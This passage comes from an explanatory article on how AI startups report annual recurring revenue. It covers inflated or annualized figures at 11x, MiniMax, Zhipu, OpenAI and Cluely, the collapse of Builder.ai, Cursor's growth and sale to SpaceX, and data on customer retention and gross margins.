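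The startup 11x, which sells an AI sales agent, reportedly kept counting such contracts after customers had left. Wilkins, in *Startup Reportedly Claimed Fake Clients as Its AI-Powered Sales Bot Flailed*, summarizes a TechCrunch investigation in which an employee said the company was losing 70% to 80% of its customers. *AI Company Accused of Fraud?*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, notes that break clauses are common in startup sales and suggests that 11x may simply have tracked cancellations badly. Either way, anyone who relied on the company's ARR would have overestimated its sales.

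Annualizing revenue from a short period can overstate it even when the accounts are accurate. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, announced in August 2026 that its ARR had passed $800 million, which Huxiu reports was one week's revenue multiplied by 52. That implies $67 million a month, but the company's revenue for the whole first half of the year was $116.6 million, or about $19 million a month. At the end of August, Zhipu published one annualized figure of $1.6 billion, based on the month's revenue times 12, and another of over $2 billion, based on the last week's revenue times 52. Revenue at both companies was rising quickly, so the higher figures may turn out to be right, but a single large order in the week used would also raise them.

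OpenAI's run rate also depended on how it was calculated. In *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, Wheatley (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had given prospective investors a figure of nearly $50 billion, two months after the press had reported $68 billion. According to an unnamed source, the larger figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's, so both numbers could be accurate. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25% that day.

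Reported ARR is sometimes false. Roy Lee, chief executive of the AI startup Cluely, told TechCrunch in summer 2025 that the company had doubled its ARR to $7 million in a week. *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits Lying About $7M Revenue Numbers Last Year* (Speak, 2026) reports that he retracted the claim on 5 March 2026. The real figure was $5.2 million, according to TelecomLive's *Silicon Valley’s hottest AI metric is also its least trusted*. Before the retraction, two investors had mentioned Cluely's announcement to Garfinkle as an example of how fast startups were growing.

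Private companies can do this partly because nobody checks their figures. Chuck Eesley, a Stanford professor quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Firms' Annual Recurring Revenue Metrics Draw Scrutiny*, notes that ARR has no audit requirement and that the SEC, the US markets regulator, doesn't define it. *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) reported in late October 2026 that founders and investors were still questioning whether companies separate active business from contracts that have produced no sales.

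Some of these tricks don't affect Stripe's payment data. A contract adds nothing until the customer pays, and overstating revenue by $1.8 million in an interview doesn't change the data. But a paid pilot looks like any other payment, and an unusually good month can push a company past a milestone that it then falls below.

### What happened to Cursor and Builder.ai

Cursor kept growing long after its early milestones. Its run rate reached a reported $2.7 billion by mid-2026, according to *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese history of the company by 鲍. More than 60% of the Fortune 500 use Cursor.

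Cursor's gross margin stayed negative during that growth, meaning that it cost more to serve customers than they paid. Much of the money went to Anthropic, whose models Cursor depended on. An employee said that Cursor had at one time provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic then released a competing product, Claude Code, which by February 2026 had a run rate of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. Many programmers announced online that they were switching to Claude Code.

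In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff at an urgent meeting that the company had to build its own models. Cursor developed Composer, a cheaper model based on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also found a buyer in SpaceX, which had plenty of computing power. SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*) and completed the purchase on 14 August. It paid entirely in shares (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). The $60 billion price was about 22 times Cursor's reported run rate, so its investors did very well even though the company had not yet shown it could make a profit.

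Builder.ai, a British startup that sold AI-assisted app development, collapsed in May 2025. It had told lenders to expect $220 million in sales for 2024, but actual sales were about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). The company also cut its 2023 sales figure from $180 million to around $45 million and went very long periods without collecting payment for sales it had booked, according to DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*, which cites the Financial Times.

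A lender then seized $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts, leaving $5 million, the company's chief executive told Bloomberg (*Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized*, 2025). Silicon Canals reports that management blamed the lenders for ending a recovery in which it had cut cash losses from $32 million to $16 million. According to TechSpot, Builder.ai and the Indian company VerSe allegedly inflated their sales by sending each other nearly identical invoices. VerSe's co-founder denies this.

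Most of the revenue Builder.ai reported seems never to have existed, so the company is better evidence about false reporting than about churn. Cursor shows that an AI startup can grow from nothing to billions of dollars in revenue without that revenue collapsing, but also that it can do so while losing money on each sale. Both companies are well known because their histories were extreme, so they don't show how often fast starters last. Stripe could measure that by counting how many of the AI companies that passed $1 million in revenue in 2024 were still above that level two years later.

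### Can larger contracts and cheaper models help?

These may be problems of young companies. In ChartMogul's data, median gross retention at AI-native companies rose from 27% in January 2025 to 40% in September. Poyar suspects that many of the people who were only experimenting had left by then. If so, the remaining revenue is more dependable, even if no individual customer has become more loyal.

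Larger companies also keep more of their customers. The AI-native companies with the most revenue had twice the gross retention of early-stage ones and two and a half times the net retention, though each group had only about 50 companies. Some of the difference is selection, because a startup that loses most of its customers is unlikely to get that large. Poyar argues that much of it is real improvement as companies move to bigger business customers. The results for products above $250 a month support him, but they compare different companies rather than following the same ones as they raise prices.

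Net retention is 10 to 20 percentage points higher on annual contracts than on monthly ones. Customers who expect to stay are more likely to choose annual contracts, so a company that moves all its customers onto them may see a smaller increase.

Usage-based pricing can keep heavy users from causing losses. Of the companies in ICONIQ's spring survey that charge this way, 84% pass at least some of their computing costs on to customers. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a subscription that costs $20 to serve, then uses tokens that cost the company another $100. If the company absorbs the extra cost, it loses $20. If it bills the tokens at cost, it keeps its $80 gross profit, but its margin falls from 80% to 40% because revenue has doubled. Customers who pay by usage can also spend less without cancelling. Huxiu points out that businesses buying access to AI models often use several suppliers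 and can move work to a cheaper one at any time.

Cheaper models also lower costs for a startup's competitors, who may then cut their prices. Margins have risen since 2024, which shows that companies have kept some of the savings so far. But even the 59% margin that executives forecast for 2027 is well below the usual 80% in SaaS. The consulting firm BCG advises established software companies to expect margins of 50% to 60% on their AI business in the short term.

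Half of the companies in the spring survey plan to use more forward-deployed engineers, who work with a customer to fit the product into its business. This helps keep customers because it makes the product harder to replace, but the engineers' salaries lower gross margin if the company counts them as a cost of delivering the product.
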